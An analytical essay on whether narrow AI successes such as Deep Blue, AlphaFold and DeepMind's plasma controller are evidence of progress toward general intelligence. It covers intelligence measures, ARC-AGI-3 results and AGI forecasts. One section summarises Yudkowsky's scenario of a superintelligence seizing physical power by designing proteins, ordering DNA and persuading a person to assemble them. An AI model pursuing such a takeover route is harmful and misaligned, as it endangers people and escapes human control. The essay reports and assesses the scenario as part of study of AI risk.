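Long before AlphaFold, researchers drew conclusions about general intelligence from single successes. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual work. Chess players plan, evaluate positions and learn from books and past games, so a machine that played well would presumably have to do the same.

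IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions. According to Chollet, researchers had learned how to build a chess program, but neither the program nor that knowledge was much use beyond similar board games.

### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this kind of reasoning the "first step fallacy". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus adopted the term and wrote its history in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). He argued that early success is no basis for predicting that a project will eventually succeed, because a serious problem that nobody has noticed may lie ahead.

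Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, restates the point as the first of four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. She writes that people see a machine do something amazing in a narrow area and assume the field is that much closer to general AI. Her examples are Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, all of which had been called steps toward something larger. She also quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the Moon.

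The analogy is persuasive because we already know that trees don't lead to the Moon. In 1926 Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which rose about 12 metres, lower than many trees. It was still a step toward the Moon, because later engineers could build much larger engines on the same principle. An observer in 1926 could not have used altitude to tell whether rocketry or tree climbing was progress, and would have needed to know which method could be extended.

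The fallacy charge applies only when someone counts a success as progress toward general intelligence without giving a reason to think the method extends. Dreyfus went further and wrote that there was no reason to think AI was possible at all. That claim needs its own evidence, since a bad argument for a conclusion doesn't make the conclusion false.

Later language models weaken part of Mitchell's argument. GPT-3's successors can do a far wider range of things than it could, so the people who called it a step toward general intelligence look more right than she allowed. Some philosophers and scientists now think that AI has already reached general intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence clearly shows it does. According to Johnson, who described their argument for the University of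 California, they sort the evidence into three tiers, with ordinary conversation at the bottom, olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving in the middle, and revolutionary discoveries at the top. They hold that the best language models have passed the first two tiers, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third.

One can reject that conclusion, for example because the models still learn poorly from long experience, and still accept that GPT-3 was a step toward general intelligence. But this doesn't support the inference from narrow systems, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on text about nearly everything, whereas IBM built Deep Blue for chess. No one has made a general model by extending Deep Blue, and Mitchell's warning holds up well for narrow systems like it.

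Narrow research gave the language models an important part of their design, the transformer, which researchers at Google developed for translation in 2017. Other researchers then trained the same design on different material, but nobody turned the translation program itself into a general model. This is what we would expect if the transfer claim were true, and it does not support the continuum claim.

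### Legg and Hutter's measure

Mathematical definitions of intelligence offer a way to ask how much one mastered task is worth. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best known in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then write it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which may be any system that chooses actions. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards, such as a game. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, and Legg and Hutter allow only environments where this total can't exceed 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer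 program could describe. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter chose it to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

Suppose an agent completely masters one environment with a complexity of 20 bits. Its reward there is 1, so the environment adds 2^(−20), or slightly less than one millionth, to its score. Mastering a simpler environment of 5 bits would add 1/32, as much as mastering 32,768 environments of 20 bits.

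Twenty bits is also far too few to describe any task that people care about. Even if someone could describe protein structure prediction in 1,000 bits, perfect performance would add only about 10⁻³⁰¹ to the score.

Legg and Hutter apply their formula to Deep Blue and conclude that it would score very low. A crude program would score higher by recording which action had earned the most reward after each observation and usually repeating that action. It would play terrible chess, but it could exploit simple regularities in a huge number of environments where Deep Blue could do nothing. AlphaFold would score as badly as Deep Blue for the same reason.

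Much of this apparently decisive result against the continuum claim comes from the choice of weights. Learning to predict protein structures would add almost nothing even to the score of a system that could already do everything else, and the same is true of learning medicine or law. The tiny number therefore doesn't show that protein structure prediction is unimportant to general intelligence. AlphaFold is narrow on this measure because it scores next to nothing in all the other environments, which we knew without the formula.

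The weights are open to dispute, too. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The value of K also depends on which computer runs the programs. Legg and Hutter expect K to differ little between any two reasonable computers, but a difference of only 10 bits changes an environment's weight about a thousandfold.

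Finally, no program can calculate K exactly for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test from the definition. There are no scores for AlphaFold and GPT-6 Astra that someone could look up and compare.

### Chollet's measure, applied to AlphaFold

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills also has a mathematical form. Slightly simplified, it is:

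I = average over tasks of [ ω θ Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as success, and ω is the value that people place on reaching it. C is a possible course of training that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of that course. The other three terms compare lengths of programs, much as K does:

- P stands for priors, or built-in assumptions. It is the share of the shortest successful solution that the system contains before training. If that solution is 1,000 bits long and the untrained system supplies 600 of them, P is 0.6.
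- E is experience, the relevant new information that the system receives in training, as a share of the same length. If a slow learner needs to see the same lesson many times, each repetition counts.
- GD is generalisation difficulty. It is the share of the solution that one would still have to write if one already had the untrained system and the simplest program that did perfectly in training.

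Two hypothetical systems reach the same skill on a task with a GD of 0.3. Both have a P of 0.2, but the fast learner has an E of 0.8 and the slow one an E of 3.8. With ω and θ set to 1, the fast learner scores 0.3 / 1.0 = 0.3, and the slow one scores 0.3 / 4.0 = 0.075. The fast learner is four times as intelligent on this task, although anyone who compared only their final performance would call them equal.

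Chollet separates an "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" that it produces. In his example, the intelligent system is a training procedure for games and the skill program is the finished network. By the same division, the AlphaFold 2 that biologists use is a skill program. It has a great deal of skill but no intelligence in Chollet's sense, because it no longer learns. The system that might count as intelligent is the untrained network together with DeepMind's training procedure.

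| Term | AlphaFold 2 | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Skill and its value | close to laboratory accuracy on a problem that biologists care about | raises it |
| Generalisation difficulty | some new folds, but always the same kind of problem | raises it somewhat |
| Built-in assumptions | alignments, triangle updates, the geometry of residues | lower it |
| Experience | structures that laboratories spent decades measuring | lowers it |
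| Range of tasks | proteins | no credit for anything else |

These entries are judgements because the program lengths in Chollet's formula, like K, can't be calculated. The formula is still useful for comparing designs. SimpleFold has a lower P than AlphaFold 2, but its millions of training structures give it a higher E, so its simpler design doesn't by itself make it more intelligent.

DeepMind's plasma controller does poorly on this measure because, in the simulated test with a 20 cm shift in the plasma's position, learning the first task did not reduce the training needed for the second.

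In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), which is written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency but grants that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. This view is largely compatible with Chollet's, since he offers his efficiency-based definition as a useful guide for research and says that other definitions may be valid.

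Both formulas score a system, not the line of research behind it, which is a bigger limitation when asking what AlphaFold shows. AlphaFold could score low even if its methods were very useful for building a general system, just as Goddard's rocket would have scored badly on any measure of spaceflight. Nor would a high score have shown that the methods were useful for that purpose.

### A test built on Chollet's idea

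Chollet designed a set of puzzles in 2019 to test how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series and describes its latest, interactive version in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win, over a series of increasingly difficult levels. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would be of little help.

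The score for each completed level is (h/a)², up to a cap, where h is the number of actions in a good human attempt and a is the number the AI took. If a good human attempt takes 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person would finish them all. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished it.

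Scores rose extremely fast in 2026.

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, best at the launch in March | none | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra with reasoning effort set to "none" | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories so the model can reuse earlier work.

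The dispute over harnesses began before Astra. In July, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official set-up made GPT-5.6 Sol look much weaker than it was. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was retained. When Astra came out, OpenAI announced that the new model had saturated the test with a score of 99.9%.

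TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to a widespread comparison of that figure with Sol's 7.8% because the two scores came from different harnesses. It also noted that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

ARC Prize had good reasons to distrust harnesses. Before the launch, it paid researchers to build harnesses around a few of the public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a version of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. In Chollet's terms, the harness builders had supplied the intelligence for the games where it worked.

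That objection doesn't easily apply to the Provider Adapter, which keeps a record of the model's own thinking and, according to ARC Prize, contains no advice about the games. People playing a game can also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing Astra with rival models under equal conditions, and the 99.9% figure is a fair measure of what the complete system can do. By either figure, the improvement since March is very large. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

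The test doesn't establish whether Astra acquires skills as efficiently as people do, because it counts only actions inside the game. It ignores how long a model reasons before each action and everything the model learned in training, which Chollet's formula would count as built-in assumptions or experience. The designers tried to make that learning irrelevant by using unfamiliar games, but they believe developers got around a similar defence in the previous versions. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier version, the model used the benchmark's code for colours, which the prompt had not mentioned.

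To reduce this risk, ARC Prize keeps most of the new games private and deliberately made them unlike the public ones. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found eight systems with both public and semi-private scores on the first version, and their semi-private scores were 5 to 38 percentage points lower. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) separates ARC-AGI-3 results from systems that run offline on a single chip against hidden games and results from systems that use commercial models without such limits on the public games.

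Mitchell warns that benchmark names often overstate what the tests measure, and that caution applies to the "AGI" in ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark still gives much more direct evidence about generality than CASP does, because AlphaFold and the plasma controller could not attempt it, and the models whose scores on it rose so quickly are general-purpose.

### Which problems get chosen

Demis Hassabis has said in talks that a scientific problem suited to AI should have a huge space of possible answers, a clear objective to optimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator.

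Protein structure prediction meets all three conditions. If each residue in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. The objective is closeness to the measured structure, and the archive of measured structures provides the data. Plasma control also meets the conditions. Even if each of TCV's 19 coils had only two settings, there would be more than 10⁵⁷ possible command sequences in a single millisecond. The reward defines the objective, and a physics simulator provides the data instead of an archive.

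Many things that people do for a living meet only some of the conditions. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Task | Huge search space | Clear objective | Ample data or a good simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing Go | yes | yes | yes |
| Writing a program that must pass given tests | yes | yes | yes |
| Predicting RNA structures | yes | yes | not yet |
| Diagnosing a very rare disease | yes | mostly | no |
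| Teaching a class of children | yes | people disagree | little |
| Negotiating a treaty | yes | people disagree | no |
| Deciding which scientific question to study | yes | no | little |

A large search space is the easiest condition to meet. The need for a clear objective rules out the most tasks, because much of a teacher's or a diplomat's work is deciding what would count as a good result.

Hassabis's conditions are excellent advice on where to look for successes, judging by DeepMind's record. But they also make those successes weaker evidence, because a company that tries only problems suited to its methods should succeed fairly often whether or not those methods would work on other problems.

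Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at UCLA, made a related argument in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017), three years before AlphaFold 2. He held that the successes of neural networks reveal more about the problems than about the networks. Researchers had known for decades that a neural network can represent almost any relationship between inputs and outputs. They later discovered that certain tasks, such as recognising objects in photographs, involve relationships simple enough to learn from the available data. By this reasoning, AlphaFold 2 was partly a discovery about proteins, namely that the relationship between a sequence alignment and a structure can be learned from an archive of that size.

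Darwiche also thought that some successes depended on lower standards. Early researchers wanted translations as good as a human translator's, while people who use translation on the web are happy with the gist. This complaint doesn't apply to AlphaFold 2, because CASP did not lower its standard, but it partly applies to the 2022 plasma controller, which was less accurate than conventional controllers.

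AI can do some tasks that don't meet Hassabis's conditions. Developers of language models use people's ratings of answers where there is no clear objective, and an enormous amount of ordinary writing where there is no specialised archive. *ARC-AGI-3* gives two conditions for automating a field with current reasoning models: the model must know enough about the field, and something must be able to check its answers exactly. These conditions still exclude much of the table. Evidence that AI can teach children well would have to come from attempts to teach children, because AlphaFold's success is very weak evidence about tasks without a clear objective.

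### A worked example of selection

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of selection. Suppose that each attempt at a new scientific problem has a 0.2 chance of a spectacular success if a laboratory's methods transfer widely, and a 0.1 chance if they don't. An observer starts out 25% confident that the methods transfer, which is odds of 1 to 3.

In the first case, the laboratory names one problem in advance, tries it and succeeds. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. Multiplying the odds by 2 gives 2 to 3, so the observer's confidence rises from 25% to 40%.

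Now imagine that the laboratory tries 20 problems, and the observer hears only that at least one attempt succeeded. The chance of this is one minus the chance that all 20 failed:

If the methods transfer: 1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.988

If they don't: 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.878

The likelihood ratio is 0.988 / 0.878, or about 1.13, so confidence rises only from 25% to about 27%. The success may be as impressive as before, but the observer would have expected to hear of one in either case.

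The full record would be much more informative.

| What the observer learns | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One problem, named in advance, succeeded | 2 | 40% |
| At least one of 20 succeeded | 1.13 | 27% |
| Exactly one of 20 succeeded | 0.21 | 7% |
| Exactly three of 20 succeeded | 1.08 | 26% |
| Exactly five of 20 succeeded | 5.5 | 65% |

If an observer learns that one attempt succeeded and the other 19 failed, the results together are evidence against the transfer claim. The same reported success can therefore justify 40% or 7% confidence in the claim, depending on how the unreported attempts turned out.

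These results depend on the assumed rates. If methods that don't transfer had only a 0.01 chance of success on each problem, hearing of at least one success in 20 would have a likelihood ratio of about 5.4 and raise confidence to 64%. Selection matters most when successes are fairly common under both hypotheses. Someone who thinks AlphaFold 2 would have been nearly impossible without widely useful methods can reasonably treat it as stronger evidence than the first set of numbers suggests.

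CASP's blind test kept DeepMind from choosing which proteins it was tested on, but DeepMind still chose to work on proteins, and outsiders don't know how many other problems it considered or abandoned. In a better test of the transfer claim, someone outside DeepMind would draw up a list of scientific problems, and DeepMind would try them all and publish every result.

### Two successes from one laboratory

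AlphaFold and the plasma controller are very different scientific applications, but they count as two separate pieces of evidence only if their successes are independent. With the first set of rates above, two independent successes on problems named in advance would have a combined likelihood ratio of 2 × 2 = 4 and raise confidence from 25% to 57%.

Multiplying the ratios like this is correct only if, once we know whether the methods transfer, the first success makes the second no more likely. In general, the second ratio has to take account of the first success:

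combined ratio = [P(A | H) / P(A | not H)] × [P(B | H and A) / P(B | not H and A)]

After AlphaFold, there is good reason to think that DeepMind has talented people, plenty of computing power and a leader who picks suitable problems. All of these make a second success more likely even if the methods don't transfer widely. Suppose that they raise its chance to 0.6 if the methods transfer and 0.5 if they don't. The second success is then only 1.2 times as likely if the methods transfer as if they don't. The combined ratio for both successes is 2.4, and confidence that the methods transfer rises to 44% instead of 57%.

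Successes by other teams help distinguish what the method contributes from what its inventors contribute. Next Step Fusion's runs on the DIII-D tokamak help in this way, but they don't add a new kind of task. A success by an unrelated team on a problem that meets fewer of Hassabis's conditions would be the most informative addition.

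## What forecasters concluded from these systems and how their forecasts fared

People who build or study AI may know things that no published test shows, so their forecasts can be evidence about how near general intelligence is. But a forecast combines many observations into a single date. If an expert expects general intelligence soon partly because of AlphaFold, treating AlphaFold and the expert's forecast as separate evidence counts AlphaFold twice. To avoid this, we need to know why the expert chose that date.

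Protein folding came up in arguments about advanced AI well before any program could predict structures accurately. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, cited it as a problem hard enough to hold back even a very intelligent machine. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence, a machine far smarter than any person, to solve it.

### Hard problems as a brake on AI

Naam wrote two guest posts in early 2014 about runaway AI, in which a machine designs a more intelligent machine, which designs another, and so on. He pointed out that computing had become trillions of times cheaper since the 1950s, yet chemists still struggled to simulate molecules. Even with the fastest, least accurate methods, doubling the size of the problem quadruples the work. For other problems, including some kinds of protein folding, the difficulty grows exponentially. If each residue in a chain could take three positions,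 for example, ten extra residues would multiply the number of possible shapes by 59,049. Naam thought making a mind more intelligent might be a problem of this kind.

One of his readers, Paul Baumbart, worked out the consequences in a spreadsheet. He assumed that a designer with an intelligence of 1 can build a machine with an intelligence of 2. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence, a designer twice as able can build a machine only √2 times as intelligent:

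next machine = 2 × √(designer's intelligence)

The machines then have intelligences of 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4 but never passing it. If the difficulty grows exponentially, the limit is lower, at about 3.1 on one natural reading of the rules. Naam concluded that almost any difficulty that grows faster than intelligence would prevent a runaway.

Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, praised the posts but compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, which depends on a string of probabilities that nobody knows precisely. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, gave a more detailed rebuttal. Proofs that a problem is exponentially hard usually concern exact solutions to its worst cases, and a good approximation is often enough. For example, finding the shortest route through a long list of cities is famously hard, but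 programs have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

Gwern also objected that the spreadsheet gives every machine the same computing power, whereas a real AI might obtain more computers or run many copies of itself. Even if progress levels off, the limit may be far above human ability. In the example above, it is four times the ability of the first machine's designers. A small advantage can also have large effects. The best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, which is enough to win 99.8% of five-game matches.

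AlphaFold 2 strongly supports Gwern's point about approximation. According to Fortune (2021), CASP's organisers declared that DeepMind had essentially solved protein structure prediction. AlphaFold 2 did this without searching through the possible shapes or simulating the physics exactly. Natural proteins are also unlikely to be the worst cases, because a protein that took years to fold would be useless to a cell.

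Naam's statement about folding may still be true, since he said only that some important cases are exponentially hard. The mistake was to expect that this would prevent a useful solution. AlphaFold 2 provides almost no evidence against his main claim, that better minds are difficult to design, because its designers could train it on an archive of correct answers, and no such archive exists for minds more intelligent than any yet built.

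### Folding as a step in Yudkowsky's scenario

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined how a superintelligence with only an internet connection might gain power over the physical world. It learns to design proteins that perform chosen chemical functions, orders the matching DNA from commercial laboratories, and persuades someone to mix the products. The proteins form a simple molecular machine, which builds better ones. He guessed that these steps might take about a week once the superintelligence had solved protein folding. He presented the scenario only as one he had thought of himself.

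Some people asked how Yudkowsky could know that protein folding was solvable. He later wrote that AlphaFold 2 had settled the question "far below the level of superintelligence". One reader objected that AlphaFold 2 relies on the sequences of related natural proteins, which a newly invented protein would not have. Yudkowsky replied that his scenario also requires solving a harder problem, which AlphaFold 2 had not solved. A designer has to start from a chemical function and find a protein that performs it in wet surroundings full of other molecules.

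His 2008 scenario already required proteins with chosen functions, so he did not add this condition after the event. AlphaFold 2 therefore confirmed a smaller prediction than the one his scenario needs. A protein's shape alone doesn't reveal which reactions it takes part in or how fast they run. Designers have made progress on the harder problem of creating proteins with chosen functions, but they still depend on laboratory tests. When Swanson and colleagues' AI agents designed nanobodies, people had to make 92 of them to find two with the desired improvement.

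The scenario also assumes that a sufficiently intelligent machine could get its designs right with hardly any experiments. AlphaFold 2 is poor evidence for that, because it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

Before 2020, someone might have taken solving protein folding as a sign that a superintelligence was near. Because AlphaFold 2, a narrow program, did it, the achievement is now only weak evidence of general ability.

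### Hassabis's changing dates

Hassabis ran DeepMind when it built both AlphaFold and the plasma controller, so few people are better placed to judge what they imply about AGI. His public forecasts of the time until AGI became much shorter during 2026.

| Date and occasion | Forecast | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, interview with Axios | 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026, panel at Davos | 50% chance by the end of the decade | even chance by about 2030 |
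| January 2026, interview at Davos | 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 |
| May 2026, Google I/O conference | possible within five years | by 2031 |
| Around the start of June 2026, Stanford | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026, Wall Street Journal profile | 2 to 3 years | 2028 to 2029 |

RTVI's *В Google предсказали появление сверхразумного ИИ в ближайшие 10 лет* relays the December interview, and the World Economic Forum published a transcript of the January panel. The Decoder (2026) reports the May forecast, and Mint carried the October profile. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures.

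The size of the change depends on which January statement we start from. If we start from the interview, the middle of his range moved about four years in nine months, from 2033 to 2029. But on the panel he had already given an even chance of AGI by about 2030, which makes the shift only a year or two.

In the January interview he also defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. He gave the example of inventing a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, and contrasted it with solving a problem such as protein folding. His standard for AGI was therefore well above AlphaFold, which had succeeded on a problem that met his three conditions for suitability to AI. He has since proposed an "Einstein test". In the version Exame (2026) gives, an AI with only the knowledge available in 1901 would have to reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905. In The Free Press Journal's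 version, it would start from the knowledge of 1911 and derive general relativity.

In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) compared the January interview with the Stanford talk and agreed with Hassabis's earlier position. Marcus accepts the same definition of AGI but argues that it won't arrive this decade, for the reasons Hassabis himself had given, such as current systems' inability to invent theories or new kinds of art.

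Marcus is right to ask what changed, since the date had moved by several years while the definition stayed the same. But forecasts should change with new evidence, and he doesn't discuss whether any had appeared between January and June. The October forecast, which came after he wrote, makes his question more pressing.

The reasons Hassabis gave in public this year have little to do with narrow systems. At Davos he said programming and mathematics are easier to automate because a computer can check the results, while natural science takes longer because some predictions have to be tested by experiment. Protein research is therefore closer to the work he expected to go slowly. He thought one or two ingredients might still be missing, but that progress could speed up if AI systems learned to improve themselves without human help. Fortune (2026) summarises his view at the time as a 50% chance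 of AGI within the decade, though not from models built exactly like today's.

Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) attributes part of the AI chief's growing confidence to progress with agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. After the May conference, he described them as practice for AGI. Agents are built on general-purpose models, so this reason for confidence rests on a different line of research from AlphaFold's. In April, he had listed continual learning, memory and reasoning among the unsolved problems.

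He mostly mentions narrow systems as history or as a standard for judging the importance of future breakthroughs. In December he said that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs as important as the transformer or AlphaGo. According to Exame, he wrote in March that AlphaGo had shown that learning and search could be applied to scientific problems. That is a version of the transfer claim, but it doesn't imply any particular date for AGI.

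It is hard to know how much weight to give Hassabis's forecasts. He sees unpublished models, which is a good reason to take him seriously, but he also has a financial interest in AI and has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public pay attention (Tom's Guide). His older forecasts don't offer much of a track record. In May 2023 he expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years" (Fortune, 2023). Today's language models arguably fit that description, but the forecast was too vague to score.

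Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, drew the opposite lesson from narrow systems. In *AGI Progress Report*, a letter from the early years of chatbots, he recalled that IBM's Watson and DeepMind's AlphaGo had led some people to overestimate the technology behind them. He warned against doing the same with language models and said AGI might be "a 50- or 100-year journey". His warning about Watson holds up well, but the comparison with language models now looks weaker because they have since become far more general than Watson ever did.

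### Metaculus before and after the two results

If forecasters had seen AlphaFold 2 or the plasma controller as a large step toward AGI, their predicted dates for AGI should have moved earlier soon after each announcement. Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part, has collected forecasts about AGI since 2020, so its record offers a rough check.

Its question on "weakly general AI" is when one system will be able to do four tasks, including passing a kind of Turing test and doing well on a school exam. One forum user warned that AI had almost mastered all four by 2022, and that a single system able to do them all would still fall far short of automating all human work. The forecasts below come from people who wrote them down at the time.

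| When people recorded it | Forecast for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| November 2020, before the AlphaFold 2 result | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| 12 April 2022, two months after the plasma paper | 2036 |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 |

The readings up to 12 April come from the forum thread *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022). Scott Alexander reported the next one in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), and the last two are from the blog post *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022).

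In the year after AlphaFold 2, the forecast date for AGI moved back by 15 years, which counts against the idea that the result persuaded forecasters AGI was near. AlphaFold 2 may still have had an effect, since the date might have moved even further without it. One person in the thread wondered whether forecasters were disappointed that OpenAI had not announced GPT-4. There seems to be no published analysis of the days just after the AlphaFold 2 announcement, and even a sudden change then would be hard to interpret. *Import AI 226* (Clark, 2020), a newsletter from the following week, covered AlphaFold alongside a Chinese language model and a Google program that controlled high-altitude balloons. The program kept real balloons in range of their base stations 79% of the time, against 72% for the alternative, so the plasma controller was not the first impressive result of its kind.

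The forecast did fall sharply in 2022, but the timing doesn't suggest that the plasma paper, which appeared in February, caused it. Alexander reported that the date had been drifting around the 2040s for about a year and then fell to 2033 in April. He linked the fall to three new results on general methods: DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from descriptions; PaLM, a language model; and Chinchilla, a study of how to train language models more efficiently.

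Forecasts on a related Metaculus question, with stricter conditions for AGI, show a similar fall. In the comments on Chris_Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), Gwern thought the trend had reversed around December 2021, before the plasma paper. Another commenter replied that the data were too noisy to identify the month. If Gwern is right, the paper came too late to start the fall. If the change came in April, other results came much closer to it than the paper did.

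Some of the April fall may have had causes other than technical results. Yudkowsky had just published a very pessimistic post about AI, and Alexander worried that people in a small community were copying each other's alarm. The number of forecasters had also risen from 284 to 354 in a month. If the original 284 kept their dates and the 70 newcomers all chose very early ones, the median would have moved much earlier without anyone changing their mind, to a date by which only 38% of the original group expected AI to arrive.

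These forecasts have not fared well so far. The Decoder once reported that Metaculus expected weakly general AI in January 2026. By July 2026, after that date had passed, Metaculus listed August 2028, and October 2032 for the stricter question. In 2023, one of Chris_Leong's readers fitted a straight line to the forecasts for the stricter question and found that the predicted date would match the current date in October 2025. Using only data from 2022 onward gave October 31, 2023. Both dates have also passed, which suggests that a trend in people's opinions is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive.

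Metaculus users also misjudged a question about protein prediction itself. Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021) shows that they gave DeepMind's parent company a 90% chance of winning at CASP15. DeepMind did not enter, so Alphabet didn't win. The forecasters had good reason to trust AlphaFold, which many of the best groups used, but their forecast also depended on a company's plans, a weakness that forecasts of AGI share.

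### What surveys of experts can show

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by about 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The date barely changed between the first two surveys, although AlphaFold 2 and the plasma controller both appeared in that period. It moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. As with Metaculus, this suggests that general-purpose models impressed forecasters more than narrow ones did, although the surveys had different respondents, who weren't asked what had changed their minds.

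Small differences in wording also change forecasts a great deal. Other researchers in the same 2016 survey answered a question about when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their combined date was about 2138. The two questions seem to describe nearly the same event, yet the answers are 77 years apart.

Researchers may be better at predicting AI progress on specific tasks. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked one group of forecasts from 2016 and found a single error. The experts had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds by the time of the check. Skill at forecasting how AI will do at a particular game or school essay is only a weak reason to trust experts about AGI, because nobody has yet been able to check their AGI forecasts.

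*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a 2022 tournament that included superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. They were asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI exists, and their median forecasts were 1% by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050. AlphaFold 2 had already been famous for more than a year, so it evidently hadn't convinced them that AGI was close.

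In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that people who say AGI has already arrived confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. If this is right, experts who moved their forecast dates for AGI because of benchmarks may have moved them too far.

A survey that collects only expected dates for AGI can't show whether this happened, or whether AlphaFold influenced anyone's answer. Two experts may both choose 2040, one because of AlphaFold and the other despite it. To measure its effect, researchers could ask experts for their dates, show the CASP results to a randomly chosen half, and then ask everyone again. This would work best with people who didn't already know the results, and few AI experts are still unaware of them. Better still, researchers could have asked experts in 2019 how their dates would change if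 a program matched laboratory accuracy on most proteins within two years.
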